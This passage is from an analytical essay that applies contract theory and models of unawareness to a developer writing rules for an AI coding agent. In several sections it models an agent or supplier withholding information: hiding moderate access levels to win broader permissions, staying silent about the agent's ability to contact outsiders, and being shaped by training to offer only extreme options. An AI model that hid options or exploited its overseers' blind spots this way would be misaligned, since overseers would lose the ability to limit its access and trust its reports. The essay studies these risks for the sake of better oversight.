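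Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, showed how serious this problem can be. In his model, only one of *n* possible future trades will turn out efficient, and the parties cannot prevent renegotiation. As *n* grows, the best contract achieves little more than having no contract. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, reply to Maskin and Tirole with a model that Tirole says leads to the same conclusion. But Tirole notes that the parties in Segal's model can describe every good in advance, and the only thing they don't know is which one will be worth trading. Segal's result is a reason to doubt that elaborate contracts work, but it does not show that missing concepts are the cause.

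In Tirole's own example, it matters whether the parties can describe the innovation in advance. A research unit may produce an innovation worth 100 to a company, and their contract lets the company buy whatever the unit produces for 70 or refuse it. The company would buy at that price if they could not renegotiate, but if they can, and they bargain as equals, it refuses and then buys the innovation for 50. Tirole shows that no contract can guarantee the research unit more than half the value here. If the parties could describe the innovation in advance and a court could recognize it, renegotiation would do no harm.

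Maskin and Tirole think determined parties could prevent renegotiation. The parties could register the contract publicly and add a clause that lets either of them collect a large penalty by revealing a second agreement, so each would have a reason to reveal any secret deal.

Maskin also has an answer that allows renegotiation. Instead of paying 2*f* after a failed challenge, the seller tosses a coin with the buyer for a large sum, *g*. The buyer gains nothing on average, so has no reason to make a justified challenge fail. A risk-averse seller dislikes the gamble, and a large enough *g* makes it as bad as the original fine. Maskin imagines a computer that settles the toss as soon as the buyer presses a key to choose a deal, which leaves no time to renegotiate afterwards. After an unjustified challenge, the parties would want to cancel the toss before the buyer chooses, but the buyer would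 demand a share of the benefit. With a large enough *g*, the seller would still regret the challenge.

Segal's result also depends on how the parties renegotiate. According to *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, an efficient outcome is generally possible if bargaining can go on indefinitely and the contract lets one party set the terms while giving the other an option to trade that never expires. The same contract also allows other outcomes, so it doesn't guarantee efficiency.

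Hart later offered a different explanation of incomplete contracts. *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (2013) summarizes his argument with Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka that parties leave some gaps deliberately, because explicit clauses can make renegotiation harder. This does not explain the missing clause about outside contact, because a developer cannot deliberately leave out something it never thought of.

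### Unforeseen, indescribable and unverifiable events

The title of Maskin and Tirole's paper refers to unforeseen contingencies, but their theorem concerns contingencies that the parties cannot describe. The two are easy to confuse with each other and with events that nobody can prove to an enforcer.

| Kind of event | Does the writer have it in mind? | Can the writer describe it in advance? | Can an enforcer confirm it afterwards? | Example |
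|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen | No | No | Perhaps | Outside contact, for the developer who never thought of it |
| Indescribable | Yes | No | Perhaps | A misleading summary, which a reviewer can recognize but not define |
| Unverifiable | Yes | Perhaps | No | How carefully a supplier's staff thought about safety |

*Undescribable Contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) illustrates the middle row with US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart, who declined to define hard-core pornography but wrote, "I know it when I see it." In the paper's model, two people want to insure each other. One receives an income if event *Z* happens, and the other receives it if *Z* does not. Both know the probability of *Z*, and a court can tell afterwards whether it happened. But a full description of a state is an infinite list of features, and a contract can mention only finitely many of them.

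Al-Najjar and colleagues construct an event *Z* that no finite description helps to predict:

*P*(*Z* | *A*) = *P*(*Z*)

This holds for every event *A* with positive probability that the contract can describe. If *Z* has a probability of 0.3, it has the same probability among the cases that fit any clause the parties write. The best contract they can write in advance therefore provides no insurance.

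This extreme result requires an unusual kind of probability, in which the chance that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events happens need not equal the sum of their probabilities. Al-Najjar and colleagues argue that any model with such events must have this feature. In an earlier model by Anderlini and Felli, which uses ordinary probabilities, the parties can get as close as they like to the ideal contract by writing longer descriptions. A developer who cannot define a misleading summary may therefore get close to the ideal contract by listing many features.

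None of this applies to the developer who has overlooked outside contact. That developer could describe such contact in a sentence if they thought of it, and a network log could prove that it happened. Al-Najjar and colleagues use "unforeseen" as a synonym for "undescribable", and state that the contracting parties know the probabilities and consequences of such events. Tirole writes that for rational people "contingencies are *never* unforeseen", but at worst indescribable. He can say this because he counts foreseeing payoffs as part of rationality. The theorem thus assumes that no conception gap affects the parties' forecasts of their payoffs.

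### A clause about harm

A developer might apply the theorem's idea by writing a clause in terms of harm, such as "report anything that would cost us more than 50 hours of work". This clause covers outside contact even if the developer never thought of it. Such catch-all clauses may or may not be useful, but the theorem's guarantee is much stronger, namely that the developer would be as well off as if they could have described outside contact from the start. The table below applies the theorem's main requirements to the coding example.

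| Requirement | Wrongful deletion | Outside contact |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can forecast the payoffs | Yes | No |
| Both parties know the payoffs afterwards | Roughly, because both can estimate the repair work | Only if the developer learns of the contact, and perhaps not even then |
| An enforcer can verify what happened | Yes, from the deletion log | Yes, if somebody kept a network log |
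| The loss still affects choices the parties have to make | Yes, until somebody restores the records | Often not |
| Fines are large enough to deter lying | Perhaps for a supplier, doubtful for an AI system | The same |
| The parties cannot renegotiate, or they are risk averse | Perhaps for a supplier, doubtful for an AI system | The same |

Payoff foresight fails because the developer's forecast omits some losses. Maskin and Tirole require the probability of each set of payoffs to equal the total probability of the states that produce it. Suppose a wrongful deletion loses 200 hours and outside contact loses 100, and the two events are independent, each with a true probability of 0.05.

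| Loss in hours | Probability the theorem requires | Developer's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9025 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.0025 | 0 |

The true expected loss is 15 hours, but the developer expects to lose 10. The developer can imagine losing 100 hours but hasn't thought of anything that would cause such a loss. The buyer who overlooked the lawsuit made a similar mistake about the firm's value.

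A developer could have the right forecast without having thought of outside contact. For example, an insurer with records from thousands of similar tests might know how often they lead to a loss of about 100 hours, even if nobody had recorded the causes. With such records, and if the other conditions also held, the developer's conception gap would not harm the contract. The theorem would then be a good reply to the claim that missing concepts always make contracts worse. But new kinds of AI systems have short records, and losses from one model may be a poor guide to losses from the next.

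The theorem also requires the developer to find out what happened, because Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn the true state before they carry out the contract. A developer who never looks at the network log may remain unaware of outside contact after the test, and so would never challenge the agent's claim that there was nothing to report. The agent may know that it sent a support request without knowing what the request will cost the developer.

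Even if both parties know about the loss, they may not be able to make a contract depend on it. Maskin's contract reveals the good's value by offering the buyer a chance to trade. Similarly, if the agent deletes records, the developer must still decide how much to pay to restore them, and that decision reveals something about the loss. But if the payment company has already read an embarrassing message, there may be nothing left to decide. By Tirole's argument, the contract could then depend on the loss only if an enforcer could verify its size.

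An outgoing request that did no harm might also be evidence that the supplier trained the agent carelessly. Like the color of the widget, this evidence would be useful in a contract only if the developer had thought to mention it, and a clause that requires only reports of harm would not cover it.

Fines and enforcement are easier to arrange with a supplier than with an AI system. A supplier can lose money, although Tirole notes that limited wealth restricts what contracts can achieve in practice. An AI system has no money of its own. A developer could lower its reward in training, but this would work like a fine only if it changed how the system behaved in later tests. Maskin's contract also punishes either party for lying, so it needs an enforcer who can fine the developer. A court could do this under a purchase agreement, but nobody enforces a system prompt against the developer, who can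 rewrite it at any time. Maskin's answer to renegotiation relies on risk aversion, and it is unclear what that would mean for a language model.

Maskin concedes that it may be "too much to expect" people to forecast their payoffs as his contract requires. He suggests that limits on people's reasoning could explain incomplete contracts, but in 2002 he knew of no useful model of limited forecasting. Tirole's 2009 model of costly thinking was an attempt to provide one.

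In his 1999 survey, Tirole already doubted that people could assign probabilities to payoffs from events they cannot conceive of. He suggested that they rely on analogies with past situations, as someone might when starting a difficult research program. Two parties will usually have different experiences, so he expected them to disagree about the likely payoffs before they sign.

Such differences can undermine the theorem. Maskin and Tirole conjectured that it would still hold if the parties had different information only after the event, and later work confirmed this for parties who have the same information when they sign. But Kunimoto (2008) shows in *Indescribability and asymmetric information at the contracting stage* that being unable to describe events can matter if the parties' information differs at both stages. A developer who buys a coding agent from a supplier is likely to be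 in this situation. The supplier may have seen the agent contact outsiders in earlier tests, while the developer bases its loss forecasts on experience with programs that could not contact anyone.

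## What a better-informed agent will tell a developer who lacks the concept

A supplier that has seen its coding agent contact outsiders could tell the developer. Whether it does so depends on what it gains by telling them and on what the developer would conclude from its silence.

### When silence gives bad news away

Economists have a standard argument that a seller cannot hide bad news by staying silent. Suppose a supplier's coding agent has a reliability rating of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the developer considers each rating equally likely. The supplier knows the rating and can show or withhold the test report but cannot forge it. The developer buys ten licenses for each point of reliability it expects, and the supplier wants to sell as many as it can.

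1. If the supplier never showed a report, the developer would expect the average rating of 2.5 and buy 25 licenses. A supplier with a rating of 3 or 4 would sell more by showing the report.
2. The developer can work this out, so silence now suggests a rating of 1 or 2, and a silent supplier sells 15 licenses. A supplier with a rating of 2 can sell 20 by showing the report.
3. Only a supplier with a rating of 1 still has no reason to speak, so silence reveals the rating as reliably as a report would.

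Economists call this *unraveling*. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved a more general version in 1986, in which the seller may also show a vague certificate, such as one stating that the rating is at least 2. The buyer then assumes the lowest rating the certificate allows.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, derive the same result from rounds of reasoning. In each round, the buyer and seller discard plans that would be unwise given what the other might still do, and treat every surviving plan as possible. Without this caution, a buyer could assume the best when a certificate is vague.

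### Silence about something the developer never considered

The argument requires the developer to ask, at each step, why there is no report. A developer who has never thought of the report's subject cannot ask this, so the argument fails at the first step.

Heifetz and colleagues show this with a good whose quality has two dimensions, one of which the buyer has overlooked. In a version with invented labels and numbers, a coding agent is careful or careless, and it either can or cannot contact outsiders on its own. Being able to contact outsiders makes a careful agent more useful and a careless one more dangerous. The developer has thought about carelessness but not about outside contact, so they value every agent as if it lacked this ability.

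| The agent | Licenses sold if the supplier mentions outside contact | Licenses sold if it does not | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, can contact outsiders | 40 | 30 | Mentions it |
| Careful, cannot | 30 | 30 | Either |
| Careless, cannot | 20 | 20 | Either |
| Careless, can contact outsiders | 10 | 20 | Stays silent |

Unraveling still leads the supplier to disclose carelessness, because the developer understands carelessness and would be suspicious if the supplier avoided the subject. The supplier of the most dangerous agent therefore admits that the agent is careless, which may even make the supplier seem unusually frank, but says nothing about outside contact.

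The supplier of the best agent has the opposite interest, so it raises the subject itself. A developer who talks to several suppliers may therefore hear about outside contact from one with good news, and can then ask the others about it.

*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about a buyer who doesn't know that a product has a rating. By assumption, this buyer's beliefs don't change when the seller shows no rating, so every seller with a below-average rating prefers to hide it. In the licensing example, a supplier with a rating of 1 would then sell 25 licenses instead of 10.

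Li and Schipper tested the prediction in an experiment, reported in *Disclosure under Unawareness*. Sellers knew the quality of a good in two dimensions and could disclose verifiable information about it before buyers chose how many units to purchase. In one of the two treatments, buyers were uncertain about the first dimension and unaware of the second. Heifetz and colleagues describe the outcome as "some support" for the theory. Li and Schipper's *Online Appendix* (2025) contains instructions for samples in the United States and China.

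A seller's silence in such an experiment is weak evidence for the theory by itself, because unraveling is often incomplete even when buyers know what to ask. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, report that in earlier experiments with a single dimension, sellers frequently withheld unfavorable information and buyers remained too optimistic about what was withheld. Comparing treatments is more useful, because only the additional silence in the unawareness treatment can support the theory.

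### Costs that the developer has not thought of

A supplier may also know something about its own costs that the developer has overlooked. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) study a principal who wants to buy some quantity of work from an agent. The agent knows its cost per unit. The principal doesn't, and is also unaware of some of the costs the agent might have. Economists call each possible cost a *type* of agent.

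The agent moves first and may mention further cost types. This does not reveal the agent's own type, because the agent says only that such costs exist. The principal then offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment, and the agent picks one or rejects them all.

Suppose the developer pays the supplier to review the coding agent's logs. The developer believes that a review costs the supplier either 2 or 3 units of money, with equal probability. The first review is worth 9.5 to the developer, and each further one is worth 1 less than the one before.

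If the developer knew that the cost was 3, it would order seven reviews and pay 21. But if it put this contract on the menu, a supplier with a cost of 2 could take it and make a profit of 7. To stop the cheaper supplier from pretending to be expensive, the developer has to leave it at least as much profit as it could make by pretending. This profit is called an *information rent*. Each review in the expensive supplier's contract raises the rent by 1, so the developer orders fewer than seven reviews from the expensive supplier.

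The *virtual cost* of a type includes this effect. Number the possible costs from lowest to highest, and let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability of cost θ<sub>*i*</sub> and *F*(θ<sub>*i*−1</sub>) the probability of any lower cost. Then

virtual cost of θ<sub>*i*</sub> = θ<sub>*i*</sub> + [*F*(θ<sub>*i*−1</sub>) / *p*<sub>*i*</sub>] × (θ<sub>*i*</sub> − θ<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

The lowest-cost type's virtual cost equals its actual cost, because no cheaper type could imitate it. For a cost of 3, the virtual cost is 3 + (0.5/0.5) × 1 = 4. The developer orders reviews as long as the next one is worth more than the virtual cost, so it buys eight from the cheaper supplier for a total of 22 and six from the other for a total of 18.

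The table repeats the calculation for a developer who also considers a cost of 4, and for one who also considers a cost of 1. All types are equally likely, and for now the developer infers nothing from the supplier's mention of a new type.

| Costs the developer has in mind | Supplier's actual cost | Virtual cost | Reviews ordered | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
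| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A review might cost 4 because the reviewer also has to read the network traffic, which the developer has not considered. If the supplier says nothing, the developer offers 22 for eight reviews or 18 for six. The work would cost this supplier 32 or 24, so it would have to turn down both offers. It therefore tells the developer that some reviews cost more. In the table it then earns nothing, but in Francetich and Schipper's model it keeps a small profit, because payments are whole numbers and costs are slightly below whole numbers.

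Suppliers with costs of 2 and 3 also want the developer to know about the expensive type. A type's virtual cost depends only on that type and types with lower costs, so their virtual costs and orders stay the same as long as the developer still considers the two equally likely, as reverse Bayesianism requires. But they can now pretend to have a cost of 4, which raises each one's profit by 4, so with three types, every supplier will tell the developer about the expensive type.

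The result is different if the developer has overlooked a low-cost type. For example, the supplier may have a tool that does the first part of each review and lowers its cost to 1. Adding this type raises the virtual cost of type 2 from 2 to 3 and that of type 3 from 4 to 5, so the developer orders less from both. The profit of a supplier with a cost of 2 falls from 6 to 5, so it prefers to stay silent. A supplier with a cost of 3 also prefers silence, because its small profit from rounding shrinks with the order.

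The supplier that has the tool earns the most by hiding it. It can take the contract meant for a cost of 2, receive 22 for eight reviews that cost it 8, and make a profit of 14. If it mentioned the tool, its profit would be at most 12.

In fact, the supplier with a cost of 1 would make almost nothing by mentioning the tool. The developer can work out that suppliers with costs of 2 and 3 have no reason to mention it, so whoever does must have a cost of 1. The developer would then offer a payment that barely covers that cost. With other numbers, the lowest-cost type might gain from speaking if the developer didn't infer its cost, but the inference removes the gain. Francetich and Schipper prove that when the principal is unaware only of low-cost types, no type mentions them, however many types there are.

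Their result for high-cost types is weaker when there are more than three types. The types the principal had overlooked still speak up, but some of those it already knew about may not. In their example, the principal knows of costs of about 1, 2, 3 and 4, and has overlooked a cost of about 5. When told of it, the principal might conclude that only an expensive agent would have mentioned it, and write a menu for costs of 4 and 5 alone. The cheapest agent would then have to take a contract meant for a cost of 4 and would earn 277.92, compared with 278.98 if it had stayed silent. The difference is tiny and the principal's beliefs are rather special, but the example shows that some types may do better by staying silent.

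Francetich and Schipper summarize their findings as "Bad news are sometimes shared, good news are always withheld." In the licensing example, the supplier instead shares good news and withholds bad news. The results are consistent because a seller wants the developer to think highly of the product, while a contractor wants the developer to think the work is expensive. The supplier therefore has a reason to mention outside contact if it makes the supplier's reviews more expensive, but a reason to keep quiet if it mostly hurts the developer and would reduce sales. When both are true, neither model shows which reason is stronger.

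### Hiding the moderate option

The developer may also be unaware of actions it could permit. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal who cannot pay the agent and can only decide which actions to allow. The agent always prefers a somewhat higher action than the principal does. Before learning what the task requires, the agent may tell the principal about actions the principal is unaware of. The principal then lists the permitted actions, the agent learns what the task requires, and the agent picks an action from the list.

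For the coding agent, the actions could be levels of access, from 0 for none to 1 for complete control. On each task, the agent's preferred level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the developer always prefers a level 0.1 lower. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the level it prefers.

A developer who knows every level permits everything up to 0.8. When the agent wants 0.8 or more, it wants 0.9 on average, so the developer's preferred level in those cases averages 0.8.

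Now suppose the developer has not thought of the levels around 0.8. By Auster and Pavoni's formula, the agent does best to hide those between about 0.717 and 0.883 and reveal the rest. The developer would like a limit of 0.8 but has to choose between the edges of the gap, which are equally far from it. The model breaks ties in the agent's favor, so the developer permits everything up to 0.717 and also 0.883. The agent loses some levels just below 0.8, where the nearest permitted level is still fairly close to what it wants. In exchange, it can use 0.883 for tasks where it wants 0.9 or more.

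An agent might tell a developer about read-only access and full write access to the customer database, but not about write access to a copy. If some tasks require changes to records, the developer may approve full access because the only alternative it knows of is too restrictive.

The agent can do this only if the developer is unaware of the right option. If the developer already knows about 0.8, the agent reveals everything, provided the developer always benefits from filling gaps in the list. If the developer knows of a level slightly above or below 0.8, the agent can hide only the levels closer to 0.8 than that one. So knowing the moderate options protects the developer better than knowing the extreme ones. The gap the agent wants also grows in proportion to its disagreement with the developer.

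Whether the agent has a reason to speak also depends on whether the contract lists forbidden or permitted actions. If the developer lists only forbidden actions, the agent may take any action the developer has not thought of, so it has no reason to reveal anything. A list of permitted actions gives the agent a reason to speak, because it cannot take an action until the developer knows about it.

Auster and Pavoni also have evidence from finance, where the agent is an adviser and the principal is an investor. In a survey of about 1,400 retail investors in Italy, those who knew less about finance reported that advisers had offered them fewer products, and perceived those products as more extreme. This matches the model's prediction, but the data are self-reported, and advisers could have other reasons to offer inexperienced clients fewer products.

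Lei and Zhao (2021) model a similar financial setting in which the principal has overlooked events instead of actions. According to Francetich and Schipper, the agent in this model reveals only some of the missing events, and principals who are unaware of more events delegate a larger set of projects. This is worrying for oversight, since developers who understand less would ideally permit less. A developer who has not thought of outside contact may see no reason to restrict the tasks that make it possible.

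### Approving new options later

A developer that suspects its list of actions is incomplete can add a clause that lets the agent propose more actions once it knows what the task requires. Auster and Pavoni call this renegotiation. The developer can then permit an action it could not have described when it wrote the contract, without approving unknown actions in advance.

In the example with hidden levels between 0.717 and 0.883, suppose the agent's preferred level turns out to be 0.75, and it proposes that level. The developer has only just learned of 0.75 and doesn't think of the other levels the agent could have proposed. It infers only that the agent prefers 0.75 to every level already on the list, which would be true if the agent's preferred level were anywhere between about 0.73 and 0.82. On average over that range, the developer is better off with 0.75 than with what the agent would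 otherwise choose, so it agrees.

A developer who knew about all the levels would realize that the agent always proposes exactly the level it prefers. The developer would conclude that its own preferred level was 0.65 and refuse, leaving the agent to use 0.717. An unaware developer doesn't make this inference, so it approves some proposals it should reject. But it also approves a proposal of 0.85 when the agent would otherwise have used 0.883, which is an improvement. Auster and Pavoni prove that, for a given initial list, the developer gains on average from hearing proposals, as long as it benefits from filling gaps and accepts every new action it would have been willing to add at the start.

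But the initial list changes, because an agent that can ask for moderate levels later has no need to reveal them at the start. It hides as many as it takes to get the highest possible limit. The table shows the developer's average loss in the example, multiplied by 1,000, calculated from Auster and Pavoni's formulas.

| Hidden levels | Can the agent propose levels later? | Developer's average loss |
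|---|---|---|
| None | No | 8.7 |
| Between 0.717 and 0.883 | No | 9.5 |
| Between 0.717 and 0.883 | Yes | 9.2 |
| Between 0.6 and 1 | Yes | 10.0 |

In the last row, the developer initially knows of no level closer to 0.8 than 0.6 or 1. Without later proposals, the agent would still choose the smaller gap and the developer would lose 9.5. With them, the agent hides the whole range, and the developer ends up permitting anything up to 1. In this example, later proposals help only if the developer already knows of a level within about 0.12 of its ideal limit.

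A coding agent that stops during a task to ask for approval is in a similar position. A reviewer who judges each request by itself may find them all reasonable and never consider what more modest request the agent could have made.

### When the contract writer knows more

Most research on contracts and unawareness considers the opposite case, where the party that writes the contract is aware of more than the party that accepts it. Francetich and Schipper summarize three such papers.

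- Filiz-Ozbay (2012) studies an insurer that knows of risks the customer has not thought of. The insurer has an incentive to mention some of them in the contract and stay silent about others.
- In von Thadden and Zhao (2012), an employer knows of actions that the worker has not considered. Mentioning them may lead the worker to choose a better action, but the employer then has to pay enough to make that action more attractive than the others.
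- Auster (2013) considers events that the worker has not thought of but that carry evidence about the worker's effort. Tying pay to these events gives better incentives, but writing them into the contract makes the worker aware of them, so the employer can no longer exploit the worker's unawareness.

In all three, the writer has to weigh the benefit of a clause against the effect of the other party reading it. A developer faces a similar trade-off when writing a system prompt, because a rule against contacting outsiders also draws the agent's attention to that possibility. The comparison is loose, since a language model has surely encountered the idea in its large body of training text, and the prompt can at most change what the model attends to.

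These papers also give developers reason to be careful with purchase agreements, because suppliers often write the standard terms. A supplier that knows more than its customer is in the insurer's position. Its terms list only the risks it chose to mention, so the developer shouldn't treat the list as complete.

### A paid supplier and an AI system

Unraveling fails regardless of what the agent wants. A developer who has never thought of outside contact learns nothing from silence about it, whether the agent is a greedy supplier, an honest one or an AI system that reports only what its instructions ask for. The agent's motives affect only whether it chooses to be silent.

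A supplier fits these models fairly well. It earns money from the contract, knows its own product and can decide what to put in a sales document. The main doubt is whether it knows what the developer has overlooked. Heifetz and colleagues, Francetich and Schipper, and Auster and Pavoni all assume that the better-informed party knows this exactly. A real supplier may assume that anyone who gives an agent an internet connection has thought about whom the agent might contact. It would then stay silent without hiding anything, and an incentive to disclose might not help, since the supplier wouldn't realize there was anything to say.

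Francetich and Schipper's results are hard to apply to an AI system because the low-cost types stay silent to protect an information rent, and a coding agent doesn't keep the fee for its work. Their explanation of why high-cost types speak up may still apply. Those types cannot accept the contract as it stands, and a system trained to finish its tasks similarly has a reason to report that it cannot finish one under the current rules. A developer might therefore hear about missing permissions and insufficient time, but not about permissions that are broader than necessary.

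Auster and Pavoni's model has no payments, so it carries over more easily to AI systems. It requires an agent that prefers more freedom than the principal would grant, knows of options the principal doesn't, and chooses which to reveal. The first condition is plausible for a system that scores better when it completes more tasks, since broader access often makes tasks easier. The second could hold for a system that knows a software tool better than the developer does.

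The third condition is the most doubtful, because the agent has to predict which list the developer would write after each possible disclosure. But training might produce similar behavior without this prediction. If developers reward a system for completed tasks, and it completes more of them after suggesting only a very restrictive option and a very permissive one, training could reinforce suggesting only those two. The developer's list would then have the same gap, even though the system never worked out what to hide.

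## Writing rules when you know that something is missing

The developer in the coding example had no idea that the requirements left anything out. Most real developers suspect that theirs do. Anyone who has tested a few AI systems remembers some surprises and expects more. A person has *awareness of unawareness* when they believe they are missing some relevant possibility but don't know which. A developer with this belief may write a general clause such as "no action with serious effects outside the test".

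### A thought the basic model cannot express

The basic model of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper cannot express this belief, because it has no way to express "there is something" without naming the thing. KU introspection rules out only the specific thought "I am unaware of outside contact". Writing the vaguer thought as a long "or" statement, "I am unaware of deletion or I am unaware of outside contact", fails because the developer reasons in *S*<sub>{*d*}</sub>, which lacks the vocabulary for part of this statement, and is therefore unaware of all of it.

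Halpern and Rêgo added this to the awareness-list approach with variables that stand for sentences. Their language can express "there is a sentence that the supplier is aware of and the developer is not". As Halpern and Piermont explain, Halpern and Rêgo also let the language differ from state to state. If it were the same in every state, people who were aware of everything would know that they were, because the model assumes that people know what they are aware of. With different languages, the developer can consider two states possible, one where deletion is the only issue and one where there is another. The developer is aware only of deletion in both, and so cannot tell whether the list is complete.

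*Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022) similarly adds to the lattice by giving each state a *domain of discourse*, a set of events that may include some that the state's own vocabulary cannot express. For example, a German who hears an Inuit say "Today we got muruaneq" does not know that the word "muruaneq" refers to a kind of soft, deep snow, but realizes that it refers to something.

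Suppose the domain at (*d*) and (¬*d*) includes events about outside contact. Schipper evaluates "there might be something the developer is unaware of" at (*d*) by considering the richer states that project to it, (*d*, *o*) and (*d*, ¬*o*). The developer is unaware of outside contact in both, so the statement is true at (*d*), and likewise at (¬*d*). These are the only states the developer considers possible, so the developer knows that the statement is true. KU introspection still holds, because there is no particular event that the developer knows they are unaware of.

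If the domain contained only events about deletion, the developer would not have this knowledge. The modeler chooses the domain, so the model can express the suspicion but does not explain where it comes from. Schipper cites Simon Grant and John Quiggin's argument that people should infer from past experience, and from seeing what others have overlooked, that they may be missing something.

The developer can also suspect that the supplier knows of something the developer has missed, which may restore some pressure on a silent supplier to disclose it. Halpern and Piermont argue that a buyer who knows that the seller understands every detail of the product can refuse to buy until the seller explains the relevant differences. If the buyer does not know what the seller is aware of, she cannot tell whether the seller is withholding bad news or is unaware of it.

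### An outcome called "none of the above"

In decision theory, Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) extends their earlier work on growing awareness by adding "none of the above" to the outcomes a person can describe. With two acts and two known outcomes, there are four fully describable states, and the new outcome adds five in which at least one act leads to "none of the above".

A person's bets show how likely they think an unlisted outcome is. Suppose the developer is indifferent between winning a prize if the test has an unlisted outcome and winning the same prize with a known chance of 3 percent. The developer's probability for an unlisted outcome is then 0.03. The bet can be settled without anyone describing the outcome in advance, as long as someone recognizes afterwards that it was not on the list.

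Karni and Vierø also assign a utility to the unknown outcome, which is low for someone who fears the unknown and high for someone who is excited by it. In an invented example, the developer can run the test with or without an internet connection. The probability of a wrongful deletion is 0.05 either way, but the developer thinks that an unlisted outcome, with a probability of 0.03, can happen only with the connection. If the developer dreads an unlisted outcome as much as losing 300 hours of work, the connection adds 0.03 × 300 = 9 hours to the expected loss. The developer should disconnect the agent if working offline would add less than nine hours of work. Karni and Vierø's own example compares sailing west to India with taking the familiar route around Africa.

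When a colleague mentions outside contact, the relative likelihoods of the fully describable states stay the same, as in reverse Bayesianism, but the theory doesn't determine how much probability to leave for what is still unknown. Karni and Vierø note that a discovery can make people feel less ignorant, as when explorers found a new region of the Earth and fewer remained to be found, or more ignorant, as when the structure of DNA raised new questions. Both reactions seem reasonable for the developer, who has closed one gap but also learned that the old list was less complete than it seemed.

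In *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, Walker and Dietz (2011) also use standard tools for analyzing risk and ambiguity to describe such choices. They characterize an attitude they call ignorance aversion.

### Naming a concept without being able to define it

A suspicion is more useful if the developer has a word for what they are missing. Halpern and Piermont call this *partial awareness*. Their logic distinguishes *objects*, such as a particular computer, from *properties*, which an object has or lacks. A *concept* is a combination of properties built with "and", "or" and "not". A person may be aware of a concept but unaware of some properties that define it. For example, someone may know of quantum computers from a magazine article but never have heard of a qubit.

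In their worked example, a buyer wants a computer only if it has property *Q*. Neither she nor the seller is aware of *Q*, but both are aware of another property, *P*, and of the concept "quantum computer". The buyer considers three states possible. The concept is defined differently in the third state, so she is unsure even of what it means.

| State | Has *P*? | Has *Q*? | Definition of "quantum computer" | Is it a quantum computer? | Does the buyer want it? |
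|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Has both *P* and *Q* | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Has both *P* and *Q* | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | Has neither | Yes | No |

The contract "I buy the machine if it has *Q*" would work perfectly, but nobody present can write it. "I buy it if it is a quantum computer" gives the wrong result in state 3. "I buy it if it has *P* and is a quantum computer" leads to a sale only in state 1, so it has the same effect as the first contract.

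(In the formal model, the definition in state 3 also excludes a property that belongs only to the buyer's money.)

Halpern and Piermont prove a general result for cases with finitely many relevant states. If the parties are aware of the same things, and each values objects only by properties and concepts they are aware of, they can write a contract that both accept and that leaves no gains from trade unused. If they care only about properties they are aware of, they do not need to mention concepts. The result depends on shared awareness. In another example, each party understands only one of two relevant properties, and neither can propose a good contract because such a contract would have to mention both.

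The example can be rebuilt for the coding agent. Let the objects be the agent's actions and the concept be "action with serious effects outside the test". The developer is aware of the property "uses the internet" but has not thought of "leads an outsider to act". There are again three cases:

- The agent sends a support request. It uses the internet and leads an outsider to act, and this combination is what makes an effect serious.
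- The agent downloads a software package. It uses the internet, but no outsider acts, so the effect is not serious.
- The agent runs a long calculation offline. In this case "serious effects" turns out to mean slowing down machines that other teams share, so the calculation counts.

If the support request is the only action the developer would want to forbid, the rule "no action with serious effects outside the test" is too broad because it also forbids the calculation. The rule "no use of the internet with serious effects outside the test" forbids only the support request, even though the developer has never thought of support requests.

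This works in theory because each state fixes what the concept means and whether an action falls under it. An expert could examine a computer and determine whether it is a quantum computer, but "serious" has no comparable technical definition, and the agent may have to apply it in the middle of a task. The clause also depends on the developer's concerns matching the concept. It does not help if the developer would object to a harmless but embarrassing message whose effects nobody would call serious.

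### The price of general words

*Differential awareness, ambiguity, and incomplete contracts* (Grant, Kline and Quiggin, 2012) models contracts whose parties interpret a clause differently. Each party's set of states is less detailed than the complete set, so the parties may disagree about which state has occurred and therefore about what the contract requires. Parties who foresee such disputes may prefer simpler and less ambiguous contracts.

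In *A matter of interpretation*, also from 2012, Grant, Kline and Quiggin derive the disputes from the contract's language. A contract consists of instructions of the form "if test *t* is satisfied, do *a*; otherwise do *b*". A test is *conclusive* for one party if, whenever that party judges it satisfied, they can be sure the other party will agree. It is *unambiguous* if it is conclusive for both.

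Suppose the supplier must pay compensation if the agent has serious effects outside the test. The supplier counts only financial damage as serious, while the developer also counts embarrassment. When the supplier judges an effect serious, the developer will agree, but when the developer does, the supplier may reply that an embarrassing support request cost nobody anything. The test of seriousness is therefore conclusive for the supplier but not for the developer.

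A general clause can cover possibilities that its author has not thought of, but it leaves more room for disagreement about whether it applies. A specific clause such as "The agent sent a message to a person outside the company" is much less open to dispute, but someone who has never thought of outside contact would not write it.

Grant and colleagues show that parties who strongly dislike ambiguity may choose *liquidated damages*, a fixed payment whenever one side defaults. This divides risk less finely but leaves them less to argue about. Parties who mind ambiguity less write more complete contracts. A developer could similarly charge a fixed amount for every test that someone has to stop early, although this would miss any harm that nobody noticed during the test.

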